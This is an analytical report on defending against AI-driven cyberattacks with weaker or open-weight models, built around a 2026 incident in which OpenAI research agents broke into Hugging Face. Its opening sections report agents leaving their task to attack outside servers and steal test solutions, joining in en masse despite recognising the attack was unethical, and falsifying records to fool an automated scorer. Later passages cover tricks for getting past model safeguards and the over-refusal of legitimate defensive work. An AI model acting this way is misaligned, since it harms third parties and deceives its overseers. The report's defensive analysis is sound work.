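Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by stealing its solutions, according to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI's technical report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were looking more for information about how the automated scorer worked. Many agents had impossible tasks and had found a way to produce the required answer without solving them, but they anticipated that the scorer might check how they had got it.

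OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly supports this second explanation. It reports that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct answer, because they thought the answer alone would not be enough. It was enough, because OpenAI's scorer did not check their method.

The agents did not appear to be trying to damage Hugging Face. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that the agent had sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. The agents did try to falsify their own records at OpenAI, but mainly to fool the automated scorer. A system trying to hide from its victim could have focused on deleting or falsifying Hugging Face's logs, leaving GLM-5.2 with much less to analyse. Forensic defence would therefore probably be harder against a hostile rogue system than this case suggests.

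Of 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They ran on two different OpenAI models, which is some evidence that related models can fail in the same way. This is a good reason not to rely on close relatives of an attacking model for defence, but it doesn't show that commercial copies would have joined the attack. In OpenAI's later tests, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that customers get.

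### Refusals, rerouting and retirement

Some defenders stay with an older model because it refuses less often. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said he still used Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis of attacks. That choice meant giving up much more capability in the autumn of 2026, when Opus 4.6's gap to the best model on Epoch AI's general index more than doubled in two months.

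The arrangement also lasts only as long as Anthropic keeps offering the model. When a developer retires an old closed model, a defender who depended on its looser filters has to choose between a newer model that refuses more requests and an open-weight one.

A developer may withdraw a model suddenly for safety reasons. After the break-in, OpenAI shut down the internal research model that had led the attack, and by 25 July it had also stopped using models derived from it. No customers depended on those models, but a developer that found the same fault in a commercial model would have good reason to switch it off, perhaps while customers were relying on it to defend against an attack by a related model.

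Filters can also pass a question to a different model. According to CNA, Anthropic's Fable 5 sends cybersecurity questions to an older model. A defender who chose Fable 5 because it topped the general index might therefore get less help responding to an attack than expected. The loss could be large if the older model is Opus 4.8, which succeeded less than half as often in Irregular's test of complete attacks as Mythos 5, a close relative of Fable 5.

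Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Defenders could also send records from an old attack to each commercial model in their emergency plan, using the account and settings they would use in a real incident. This test would reveal most refusals while there was still time to apply for better access or find another model. It might also show whether the provider flags the account, a risk that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, raised with Forlini.

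### Access for vetted defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer stronger cyber models to vetted defenders. Dataconomy (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had limited Mythos to around 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI took a broader approach with Trusted Access for Cyber, part of its Daybreak programme. It introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in mid-April, offered vetted security organisations $10 million in grants to use its models, and added GPT-5.5-Cyber at the end of the month.

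Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after the attack, and OpenAI announced its admission on 21 July, eight days after the agents' last recorded action. Access may help Hugging Face find flaws and prepare for the next attack, but it came too late for an intrusion that had spread from one worker to several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI had strong reasons to act quickly, because Hugging Face was a prominent company and OpenAI's own agents had attacked it. A small clinic or local council would probably wait longer.

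Even immediate admission wouldn't have solved the problem of shared failures, because the programme offers models from the company whose agents carried out the attack. Hugging Face might also have needed a place in Project Glasswing to get a strong model with fewer restrictions from a different leading developer. Defenders who want access to models from different developers should apply to more than one programme in advance.

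As of November 2026, restrictions still seemed to make OpenAI's strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, a poor choice for some defensive work. It came near the bottom of Vals AI's test of finding and patching flaws, probably in large part because of refusals. But an ordinary customer could get a slightly better result from the closed GPT-6 Sol than from the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The test did not involve logs from a real attack, so we can infer little from it about whether Sol would have accepted Hugging Face's evidence.

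### When a government restricts a model

In June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after receiving reports that someone had found a way around Fable's cyber safeguards. Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, according to a notice in Claude Opus 5's instructions that Willison (2026) quotes. Forlini reports that the government also initially asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about its safeguards.

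Fable 5 became available again ten days before agents entered Hugging Face's servers. During the suspension, a customer with access to GPT-5.5 Pro could have switched to it and lost less than one point of general ability on the September index. An organisation that relied on Anthropic alone would have had to use an older or smaller Anthropic model. A second supplier is therefore useful even if both suppliers' models make similar mistakes, because a government order may affect only one supplier.

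Governments could also restrict the weaker alternatives. Sherman points out that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American models that refused to help. He accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, hidden flaws that someone could exploit later. A defender who had already downloaded GLM-5.2 could still run it after a ban, but doing so might be illegal.

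### Models that stay inside the laboratory

The internal model that led the attack was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and only a few employees used it. Public indexes are likely to miss such a model. If the attacker comes from inside a leading laboratory, the lag of about four months that CAISI found for GLM-5.2 in cyber work is therefore a minimum.

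The attackers had other advantages that customers could not buy. They ran without the usual filters, and OpenAI gave some of them far more reasoning tokens than its public products allow. Even a vetted defender with access to the same model might have had a smaller token budget.

On 19 July, agents using another unreleased internal model also regained administrator access to OpenAI's package server, with material that earlier agents had left behind. That model belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. If it was already as good as Astra at building exploits, it would have scored more than 20 points higher on ExploitBench than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sol's users had no access to it. This is only a rough guess, because the internal model and Astra differed in the later stages of their training.

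However, part of the attack used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month. Agents running Sol repeated one of the methods for executing commands on Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data. The commercial version has filters to prevent such behaviour. A defender with access to Sol without those filters would have been closer to matching the attackers, though according to OpenAI's report, the unreleased internal model carried out most of the attack.

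### Would looser safeguards help?

The incident led to calls for fewer restrictions on American models. Delangue argued that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, who do not follow such rules. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said there was no reason to block American models from tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. Delangue has a commercial interest in this debate because the business of his company, Hugging Face, depends on open models. The company's written account is more cautious and says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

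Sacks's argument is stronger for log analysis than for building exploits. GLM-5.2 could already analyse the logs, so blocking the same work on American models did little to stop attackers. But the best American models were far better than GLM-5.2 at turning flaws into working exploits, so removing all limits would have given attackers abilities they could not get from GLM-5.2.

It is also hard to loosen filters only for people with good intentions. CNA notes that attackers have tricked models into helping them by pretending to do defensive work. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the financial firm Robert W. Baird, therefore argues for giving different users different levels of access instead of removing the guardrails. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology researcher at King's College London, warns that restrictions put defenders at a disadvantage if attackers can get capable models elsewhere.

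The filters on commercial models can stop a criminal who uses those models, and OpenAI found that its standard protections would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. But when the attacker is a rogue system running inside a laboratory with those protections switched off, the filters restrict only the defenders.

A filter that let customers submit malicious code for explanation but blocked requests for new exploits would probably have met most of Hugging Face's needs. Attackers could also use such explanations, for example to work out why an exploit had failed. Approving defenders in advance reduces that risk, but the programme needs to admit smaller organisations and keep working when the developer is dealing with its own emergency.

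## Can more computing make up for a weaker model?

More computing helps a weaker model on tasks it sometimes gets right, provided a computer can check the result. Some open-weight models are so cheap that a defender can buy dozens of attempts for the price of one attempt by a stronger model. But extra attempts don't help on a task the model can never do, and an attacker can buy more computing too.

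### What an attempt costs

In July 2026, AISI tested models on The Last Ones, its simulated company network. It put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28 on short tasks that both models solved every time.

Costs also vary widely in later tests. Mediafax gives the cost of Vals AI's attacks on simulated corporate networks, and Infosecurity Magazine gives the cost per flaw in A Security's test on web applications. For tasks outside security, Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek's new AI model is the cheapest of well-known models to run* (2026) reports August cost estimates from Artificial Analysis.

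| What the money buys | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| One attack on a simulated corporate network (Vals AI) | GPT-6 Sol $17–46 | DeepSeek $2–3 |
| One attempt to trigger or patch a flaw (Vals AI's CyberBench) | GPT-6 Sol $1.34, GPT-6 Luna $0.13 | GLM-5.3 $2.69, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash $0.11 |
| One confirmed flaw in a web application (A Security) | GPT-5.6 Sol $31.85, Gemini 3.8 Flash $9.54 | GLM-5.3 $10.49, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash $0.81 |
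| One general task (Artificial Analysis) | Claude Fable 5 $3.15, GPT-5.6 Sol $1.86 | Kimi K3 $0.86, DeepSeek V4-Flash $0.03 |

DeepSeek's models are very cheap, but open-weight models in general are not. GLM-5.3 cost twice as much as GPT-6 Sol on CyberBench and scored lower. The closed GPT-6 Luna cost only two cents more per attempt than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and scored almost three points higher. A Security's figures also omit some costs, including the cost of finding the leads that the models followed.

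### Tokens, finished tasks and machines

Developers usually charge more for each token a model writes than for each token it reads. The technology vendor Falcon Internet lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, and GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 and $20. DeepSeek V4-Flash costs $0.14 and $0.28.

These prices are a poor guide to the cost of a finished task, because some models use many more tokens than others. On CyberBench, GLM-5.3 averaged 9.3 million tokens per attempt and GPT-6 Sol averaged 3.5 million. GLM-5.3's tokens were about a quarter cheaper on average, but each attempt cost twice as much as one by GPT-6 Sol.

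AISI's $1.19 run cost just over one cent per million tokens, less than a tenth of even the smaller V4-Flash's full price for input. The likely reason is caching. An agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step, and many providers give a large discount on text they have already processed. A defender whose hosting company doesn't offer that discount could pay many times more. At V4-Flash's full input price, 100 million tokens would cost $14.

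Few defenders would save money by buying a server to run GLM-5.2 themselves. The model has roughly 750 billion parameters. It uses only about 40 billion of them for any one token, but the server still has to hold them all, which takes about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. If a suitable server costs $300,000, the same money would buy about 6,500 runs from a provider at $46 per run, or six a day for three years. At $1.19 per run, it would buy about 250,000. Defenders might still want their own server for privacy or to keep working if a provider cuts them off.

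Once a defender owns the server, further attempts cost little more than electricity until the machine is at full capacity. Owning a server therefore suits steady work, such as reading logs all day, better than emergencies, when a defender may suddenly need fifty times the usual computing.

### Forty-five tries for the price of one

If a model has a chance p of succeeding each time it tries a task, it has a chance 1 − p of failing. The chance that k independent tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, so

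chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

AISI paid $12.50 for one task with Opus 4.5, enough for about 45 tries with V4-Pro at $0.28 each. The table shows the chance of success with 45 tries at different values of p, and how many tries a defender would need for a 95% chance.

| Chance of success per try | Chance after 45 tries | Tries needed for 95% | Cost of those tries |
|---|---|---|---|
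| 10% | 99% | 29 | $8 |
| 1% | 36% | 299 | $84 |
| 0.1% | 4% | 2,995 | $839 |
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough | – |

A related measure is the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* credits this measure to Irregular. If every attempt costs the same, the average cost per success is the price of one attempt divided by its chance of success. At $0.28 per attempt and a 1% chance, a success costs $28 on average, more than twice the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5.

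If the stronger model always succeeds, V4-Pro is cheaper per success as long as it succeeds in more than about 2% of its tries. GLM-5.2 has a much smaller price advantage. It costs $6.12 against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, so it would have to succeed in more than 40% of its tries to be cheaper per success. Retrying is therefore a good strategy with DeepSeek's models but a much weaker one with GLM-5.2.

Retrying should help Kimi K3 on one task but may be useless on another. It succeeded once in ten runs on The Last Ones. If its true success rate is 10%, ten more runs would give it a 65% chance of at least one more success, about the same as a single run by the best closed models. But the true rate could also be less than 1% or more than 40%. On the other task, Kimi K3 tried to take full control through 41 browser flaws and never succeeded. Its average chance per flaw could still have been a few per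 cent, since even a 7% chance would produce no successes in 41 about one time in twenty. A defender usually can't tell from a handful of failures whether another hundred tries are worth paying for.

### When trying again doesn't help

The formula is based on the assumptions that tries are independent, that each result is easy to check, and that harder tasks take no more computing per try. All three assumptions are often false in security work.

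A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks, which its average doesn't show. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts across ten tasks. If it has a 10% chance on each task, it will probably solve nearly all of them given 45 tries at each. If it always solves one task and never solves the other nine, it will still solve only one.

A Security's test contains an example of the second kind. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, or 13 of 14, but three runs together did not find them all. If each run had an independent 93% chance of finding each flaw, the chance of missing at least one flaw in all three runs would be only about one in 200, so the model probably had a blind spot. GLM-5.3 found only 86% per run, but it missed different flaws in different runs and found all 14 over three runs. A model that does worse in a single run can therefore be the better one to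 run several times.

Crashing a program is one task whose result is easy to check, but not every crash reveals a new flaw. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes a search by the makers of the CyberGym benchmark that produced 759 crashes in 60 projects and led to nine confirmed, previously unknown flaws, or about 84 crashes per flaw. This ratio probably overstates the work for people. Only 35 of the crashes still affected the latest version of the software, and a computer can find those by running each crash again. That leaves people about four crashes to examine per confirmed flaw.

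Watching logs has no such check, and repeated tries can make the results worse. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, and a defender runs it 45 times on each event and investigates anything it flags at least once. By the same formula, if the errors are independent, 36% of harmless events will raise an alarm. On a network with 10,000 events a day, that is about 3,600 false alarms instead of 100. A majority vote would avoid this, but it would also discard a real attack that the model recognised in only a few of its tries.

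The $0.28 price is based only on tasks that V4-Pro solved every time, which were probably among the easier ones. A run through AISI's network cost four times as much, and V4-Pro did not reach the end.

Attempts on a live system can also do damage. In A Security's test, the DeepSeek model reported findings outside its assigned lead on at least 4.5% of leads, compared with under 2.5% for the other models. In a real network, an agent that strays from its lead could touch systems it has no permission to test, and 45 runs would give it 45 times as many chances to do so.

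### Longer runs

A defender can also spend the extra money on one longer run. Unlike separate short tries, a longer run gives the model time to recover from mistakes and build on earlier findings.

AISI and Irregular tested the effect of larger token budgets on their private cyber tasks, using models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and used software that condensed the model's earlier work to fit in its memory. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

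Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. Large improvements are therefore expensive, because ten doublings multiply the budget by about a thousand. The relation also allows a rough conversion from price to performance. In AISI's example, a model goes from 5% success at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, a little over five points per doubling. V4-Pro's run cost about 1/71 as much as one with Opus, so the same money pays for about six doublings, worth about 33 points at that rate. GLM-5.2's run cost more than half as much as Opus's, so the same money pays for less than one doubling, or about five points.

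A weaker model may gain much less than this. In AISI's and Irregular's tests, newer models made better use of large computing budgets than older ones. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of The Last Ones, although it could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI reports that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the same limit.

Comparisons across model generations also favour a better model over a bigger budget. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on the same network. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released 18 months later. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, which would have taken GPT-4o to only about 2.7 steps.

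Lyptus Research reported the most encouraging result for larger budgets. Giving GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens more than tripled its time horizon. At the doubling time Lyptus measured, that gain equals about ten months of progress, well over the 5.7-month lag of open-weight models.

But this gain came from a frontier model, and part of it may have been luck. According to agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus took the tasks that the model had failed at the lower budget and reran them with more tokens. Some of those tasks might have succeeded on a second try even with the old budget.

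Security work may also benefit more from long runs than other work does. AISI notes that METR's results suggest gains at high budgets may not hold for all software engineering tasks. Writing a patch is software engineering, so a weaker model may not write much better patches even if it has ten times as long.

### What a better harness adds

A better harness can improve results without a new model and sometimes without many more tokens. Semgrep concluded from its June test on missing permission checks that the harness still mattered more than the model. Opus 4.8 scored 53% in Semgrep's harness, almost twice its score in Anthropic's coding software. GLM-5.2, the weaker model, scored 39% without Semgrep's harness, which was better than Opus 4.8 did in Anthropic's software but worse than it did in Semgrep's harness.

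Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, built a harness for finding flaws in its own code. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Project Glasswing* (2026) lists its eight stages:

1. Recon: agents study the code and describe how it fits together.
2. Hunt: each agent looks for one kind of flaw in a small area.
3. Validate: another agent tries to disprove each finding.
4. Gapfill: agents return to areas that the hunt covered poorly.
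5. Dedupe: the harness merges reports of the same flaw.
6. Trace: an agent works out whether an outside attacker could reach the flaw.
7. Feedback: the results guide further searching.
8. Report: the harness writes up what is left.

This division suits a weaker model because no single agent has to follow a long plan. Cloudflare found that models did better when asked separately whether code contains a flaw and whether an attacker could reach it. The agent that checks findings runs on a different model and can't add findings, only remove mistaken ones. In an earlier version, Cloudflare also had a fresh agent compare every surviving finding with the source code again.

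Mythos Preview kept its advantage in building exploits when Cloudflare ran other frontier models through the same harness. The other models found many of the same flaws but tended to stop after describing them, whereas Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. A description may be enough for a defender who only wants to repair the flaws, although a team might leave a minor flaw unrepaired because nobody has shown how dangerous it is when combined with others.

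Like Iozzo, another independent developer reports that a good harness helps open-weight models. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes work by the developer of IronCurtain, an open-source framework for AI agents. Using a workflow designed for finding flaws, the developer reproduced well-known discoveries by frontier models with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.1. These included a flaw from 1998 in the OpenBSD operating system. Rediscovering a published flaw is easier than finding it first, because the developer knows which program to search. The workflow also found new flaws, which is stronger evidence.

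Even a very small model can benefit. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on a Mac laptop, with no source code leaving the machine. On a finance app and a voting app, the model produced about as many findings as Opus 4.6, including some that the larger models had missed. The similar counts don't mean the findings were equally accurate or serious. SRLabs stresses that this worked only with the right harness, and found that local models worked best alongside frontier models in the cloud.

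Stronger models gain from harnesses too. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that in Graphistry's test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 tasks, while Claude Opus solved 35 in Graphistry's own harness. A defender with a better harness than the attacker may catch up, but this advantage may not last long against a rogue system that can write software. Help Net Security reports that the two Astra models built or repaired their own tools while attacking Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network.

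### The attacker can spend more too

The biggest problem with using more computing to catch up is that the attacker can do the same. If each doubling of the computing budget adds the same number of points for both sides, doubling both budgets leaves the gap unchanged. AISI's short tasks fit this pattern, since the open-weight models still matched the same older closed models when every model had 20 times as many tokens.

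If the stronger model gains more from each doubling of computing, a defender with a weaker model falls further behind as both sides add computing. In an invented example, suppose the attacker's model succeeds 40% of the time and gains eight percentage points per doubling, while the defender's succeeds 20% of the time and gains five. The defender needs four doublings, or 16 times the computing, to match the attacker's starting rate. If the attacker also uses 16 times the computing, its success rate rises to 72%, and the defender needs more than 1,300 times its original computing to match that. A low price per token may therefore not help the defender for long.

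Better models can also need less computing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra gained full control through recent browser flaws much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far fewer tokens. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the hardest ones. Irregular estimated that, at the same price per token, Astra's successful runs would have cost much less than Sol's. Astra's list price is 2.5 times Sol's, which could cancel some or all of the saving.

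An attack by a frontier model is already cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens and cost $168, while its predecessor's cost $429. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* notes that these figures use public prices. At $168 each, attacks on 100 similar networks would cost less than $17,000. A rogue system running on stolen computing or on its developer's machines would not have to pay this.

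Time may be a tighter limit for the defender than money. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took about 14 minutes per attempt on CyberBench, so 45 attempts in a row would take more than ten hours, or almost 23 with GLM-5.3. A defender who rents enough computing can run all 45 at once and finish within the hour. But a long investigation is harder to speed up this way, because each step depends on what the last one found. A defender's own server also may not have room for 45 copies.

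The defender has more time before an attack begins. A weaker model can search the organisation's code every night for months, try to trigger each suspected flaw and test the patches, at a few cents or dollars per attempt. But that time can shrink to almost nothing after a software maker publishes a security fix, because attackers can use the fix to work out the flaw. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to install such fixes within hours. The centre's Peter Haigh warned that once an intruder is inside, detecting the attack helps only if the defenders react in time.

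## When is a weaker but different model worth adding?

A weaker model is rarely worth using in place of a strong one, because the defender would miss every attack that only the strong model would have caught. Running the weaker model alongside the strong one avoids those misses and can be worthwhile, but it takes more money and staff time.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the strong model normally misses 10% of attacks and the weak one misses 30%. Let s be the chance that a shared failure has disabled the strong model, so that it misses every attack. The weak model comes from another developer, and we assume for now that it still works when the strong one has failed.

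### Replacing the strong model

Including shared failures, the strong model's miss rate is

s + 0.1(1 − s)

Replacement is worthwhile only if this exceeds the weak model's 0.3, so s must be above 22%. That is a very high chance for a failure nobody has noticed yet.

The threshold for s falls quickly as the other model improves. If that model misses 12% of attacks instead of 30%, s only has to exceed 2.2%. Someone who worries a little about shared failures could therefore reasonably switch to a rival's model that is almost as good, but not to one that is much weaker.

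### Adding the weak model

Now set s at 5%. The strong model alone misses 14.5% of attacks: 5 points from shared failures and 9.5 points from ordinary misses. The defender adds the weak model and investigates whenever either model raises an alarm. Suppose the weak model catches 20% of the strong model's ordinary misses, and 70% of attacks during a shared failure. The pair then misses

0.095 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.091, or 9.1%

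The 20% is a cautious figure, based on the assumption that attacks that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other. If the two models' misses were independent, the weak model would catch 70% of the attacks the strong one missed, the same share as it catches of all attacks.

The defender could also run a second copy of the strong model. Suppose the copy catches 10% of the first one's ordinary misses by luck. It catches nothing during a shared failure, so the two copies together miss 13.6%.

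All these inputs are guesses, so the table shows what happens to the miss rate when they change.

| Change to the example | Strong model alone | With a second copy | With the weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (s = 5%) | 14.5% | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| s = 0 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| s = 1% | 10.9% | 9.9% | 8.2% |
| s = 20% | 28.0% | 27.2% | 12.4% |
| The weak model catches no ordinary misses | 14.5% | 13.6% | 11.0% |
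| The shared failure also disables the weak model | 14.5% | 13.6% | 12.6% |
| The weak model catches no ordinary misses and the shared failure disables it too | 14.5% | 13.6% | 14.5% |

The weak model is the better addition in every row except the last. Even if it catches no ordinary misses, it beats a second copy when s is above about 1.4%. Nobody can measure s, but the weak model can be the better choice even if a defender thinks a shared failure is unlikely.

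### Misses caught per dollar

The general rule is to add whichever model catches the largest share of the first model's misses per dollar. In the original example, the weak model catches 37% of those misses, and a second copy of the strong model catches 7%. The weak model's performance on attacks the strong model already catches is irrelevant.

The cost comparison has to include false alarms and upkeep. Suppose a second copy of the stronger model costs $100,000 a year and mostly repeats the first copy's false alarms. Computing for the weaker model costs only $20,000 a year, but hosting it, maintaining its harness and testing its updates cost another $80,000. It also raises 100 extra false alarms a day. At three minutes each and $55 per hour of staff time, these cost about $100,000 a year, five times as much as the computing.

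If the weak model costs $200,000 in total, it still catches about 19% of the strong model's misses per $100,000, compared with 7% for the second copy. If shared failures never happened, both would catch 10% per $100,000, so at these prices the weak model is the better buy only because of the risk of a shared failure.

Extra alarms can also cause misses. If the added workload made staff overlook more than about 6% of the real attacks the pair flagged, the defender would be no better off than with the strong model alone.

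At least some of the weak model's alarms have to reach a person directly. If the strong model reviewed all of them first to dismiss the false ones, it would also dismiss real ones in a shared failure, and the defender would lose most of the protection that justified adding the second model.

False alarms are less of a problem when a computer can test them. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a system for finding flaws in Windows that uses one frontier model for the hardest reasoning, cheaper distilled models to debate findings, and a second frontier model as an independent check. A suspected flaw becomes more credible if the models arguing against it can't refute it. The system then tries to trigger the flaw where possible. It found all 21 flaws planted in a private test program and raised no false alarms, but we can't tell from this result how much the second frontier model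 contributed.

### What second models catch in tests

Song (2026) ran a test quite close to the invented example in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. The test used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with 150 planted errors. One review by Opus 4.6, in a fresh session, found 56 errors and missed 94. A second review by Opus 4.6 caught 8 of those 94 (9%), while a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 29 (31%).

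But GPT-5.4 wasn't weaker than Opus 4.6, since it found more errors on its own (64). Two reviews by GPT-5.4 also did almost as well as one by each model, and the difference was small enough to be chance. So the benefit may have come as much from GPT-5.4's ability as from its being different.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, is a better stand-in for a weak defender. It found 20% of the errors in an average review, against 27% for Opus 4.6. Song advises against using such lightweight reviewers, but bases that advice on how well they do alone. A rough estimate from the published detection rates and overlaps is that Flash would have caught 10% of the errors Opus 4.6 missed, while a second Opus review would have caught 12%. On that estimate, Flash would be a slightly worse addition than a second Opus review at the same price, and a better one if it cost much less.

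The study has one author, has not been peer reviewed, and used an automatic matching program to determine which errors each review had found. The Opus review that found 56 errors was also unusually good, as two others found 37 and 29. About two-thirds of the reports matched no planted error, though some of these may have identified real mistakes. Models from other developers also raised their own kind of false alarm, sometimes reporting that a tool or feature didn't exist when it did. A defender using an older model can expect more of these false alarms, because its training data won't cover recent software.

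*Agents Built From Alloys* reports results from XBOW, which sells AI agents that test websites by attacking them. In XBOW's benchmark, an agent is given the part of a site to attack and the type of flaw to look for, and has to prove that the flaw exists. Two attempts by Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0 solved 57.5% of the tasks, and two by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 46.4%. One attempt by each model together solved 57.2%, so after one attempt by Sonnet, a second by the weaker Gemini was about as useful as a second by Sonnet.

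XBOW got its best result, 68.8%, by switching between the two models at random within each attempt. Each model received the other's messages as if they were its own earlier work, so one could supply an idea the other lacked. Mixing models from the same developer brought no such gain, and XBOW warns that a model far behind the others can worsen the mixture's results. Switching also requires storing the conversation separately with both providers to get their discounts on repeated text. Switching is a promising way to search for flaws before an attack, but it is a poor guard against a shared failure, because a compromised model's messages would mislead the other.

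For writing patches, a second model may add almost nothing. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested 14 models on 56 flaws and found only two that exactly one model could repair. The models mostly repaired the same easy flaws and failed on the same hard ones. They were older models and had one attempt each, but a defender who wants better patches would probably gain more by spending the money on a stronger model.

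### Why mixing models can make answers worse

Early results from mixing models were more promising. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had several models answer a question and then had a model combine their answers. A mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

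In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the variety of models helped. They compared a mixture of six models with Self-MoA, which uses six answers from the best of the six. The same model combined the answers in both cases. The mixture scored 59.1% and Self-MoA scored 65.7%. The six models scored between 25% and 53% on their own, so most of the answers in the mixture were much worse than the best model's.

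To separate quality from variety, Li and colleagues tested over 70 combinations of smaller models and fitted the equation

t = αq + βd + γ

where t is the mixture's score, q the average accuracy of its members and d a measure of how varied their answers are. The coefficients α and β show how much the score rises when quality or variety increases by one standard deviation, and γ is a constant. Both helped on all three benchmarks, but quality helped more. On questions about what a program does, α was 4.5 and β was 1.4. On general knowledge the two were much closer, at 2.6 and 1.8.

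In another experiment, Li and colleagues combined 30 answers from one model and then added a second model. Accuracy rose by around 2% when the second model was about as accurate as the first, but fell by more than 1.5% when it was 5% less accurate.

This result doesn't carry over directly to defence. A mixture has to settle on one answer, so a wrong answer from the weak model can replace a right one from the strong model. In an alarm system where staff investigate whenever either model raises an alarm, the weak model can add detections and false alarms, but it can't cancel the strong model's detections.

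The advantage disappears if both models have to agree. In the invented example, when the strong model is sound, the weak model catches 70 of 100 attacks, including two of the ten that the strong one misses, so both catch only 68. They never both catch an attack during a shared failure, so requiring agreement would miss 35% of attacks overall, more than using the weak model alone.

Voting has this effect in real tests too. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) combined ten models and counted code as flawed only if at least six agreed. The group raised fewer false alarms when checking patches, but it missed more flaws than most of its members alone, because the vote discarded flaws that only a few models noticed. *RAL2M* (2026) also warns that several weak models that make the same mistakes can outvote a strong one. If the defender relies on a vote, adding three similar open-weight models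 to one frontier model could therefore be worse than adding one.

When a defensive job needs a single answer, such as whether to shut down a server or which account an intruder used first, the choice of models to combine can matter a great deal. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) compared ways of choosing models for a mixture. In one test, the best single model scored 38%, an equal mixture of all seven models scored 34%, and a mixture chosen for how well its members complemented one another scored 50%. Only 8% of the answers in the complementary mixture came from the best single model. But in another test, the gain over the best model was less than three points.

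In *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found something similar with small models trained to recognise flawed code. When flawed code was rare in the data, as it usually is in practice, boosting was the only standard method that helped. Boosting trains each new version of a model to concentrate on the examples that earlier versions got wrong. Developers could similarly train a second defender on attacks that their first one missed.

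### How distillation narrows the gap

The best second model would be nearly as strong as the first and fail on different attacks. Distillation makes it easier to build a second model of that strength, but may make it harder to get one that fails differently. The developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and records its answers, often with the reasoning written out, then trains a weaker model, the student, to produce the same text. In the original form of the method, the student is also trained on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next word, which an outsider usually can't see.

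DeepSeek did this openly with its own model, R1. It trained smaller Qwen models on about 800,000 of R1's answers, or roughly four billion tokens. R1 scored 71.5% on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. The student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%, so a student can be too small to gain most of its teacher's ability.

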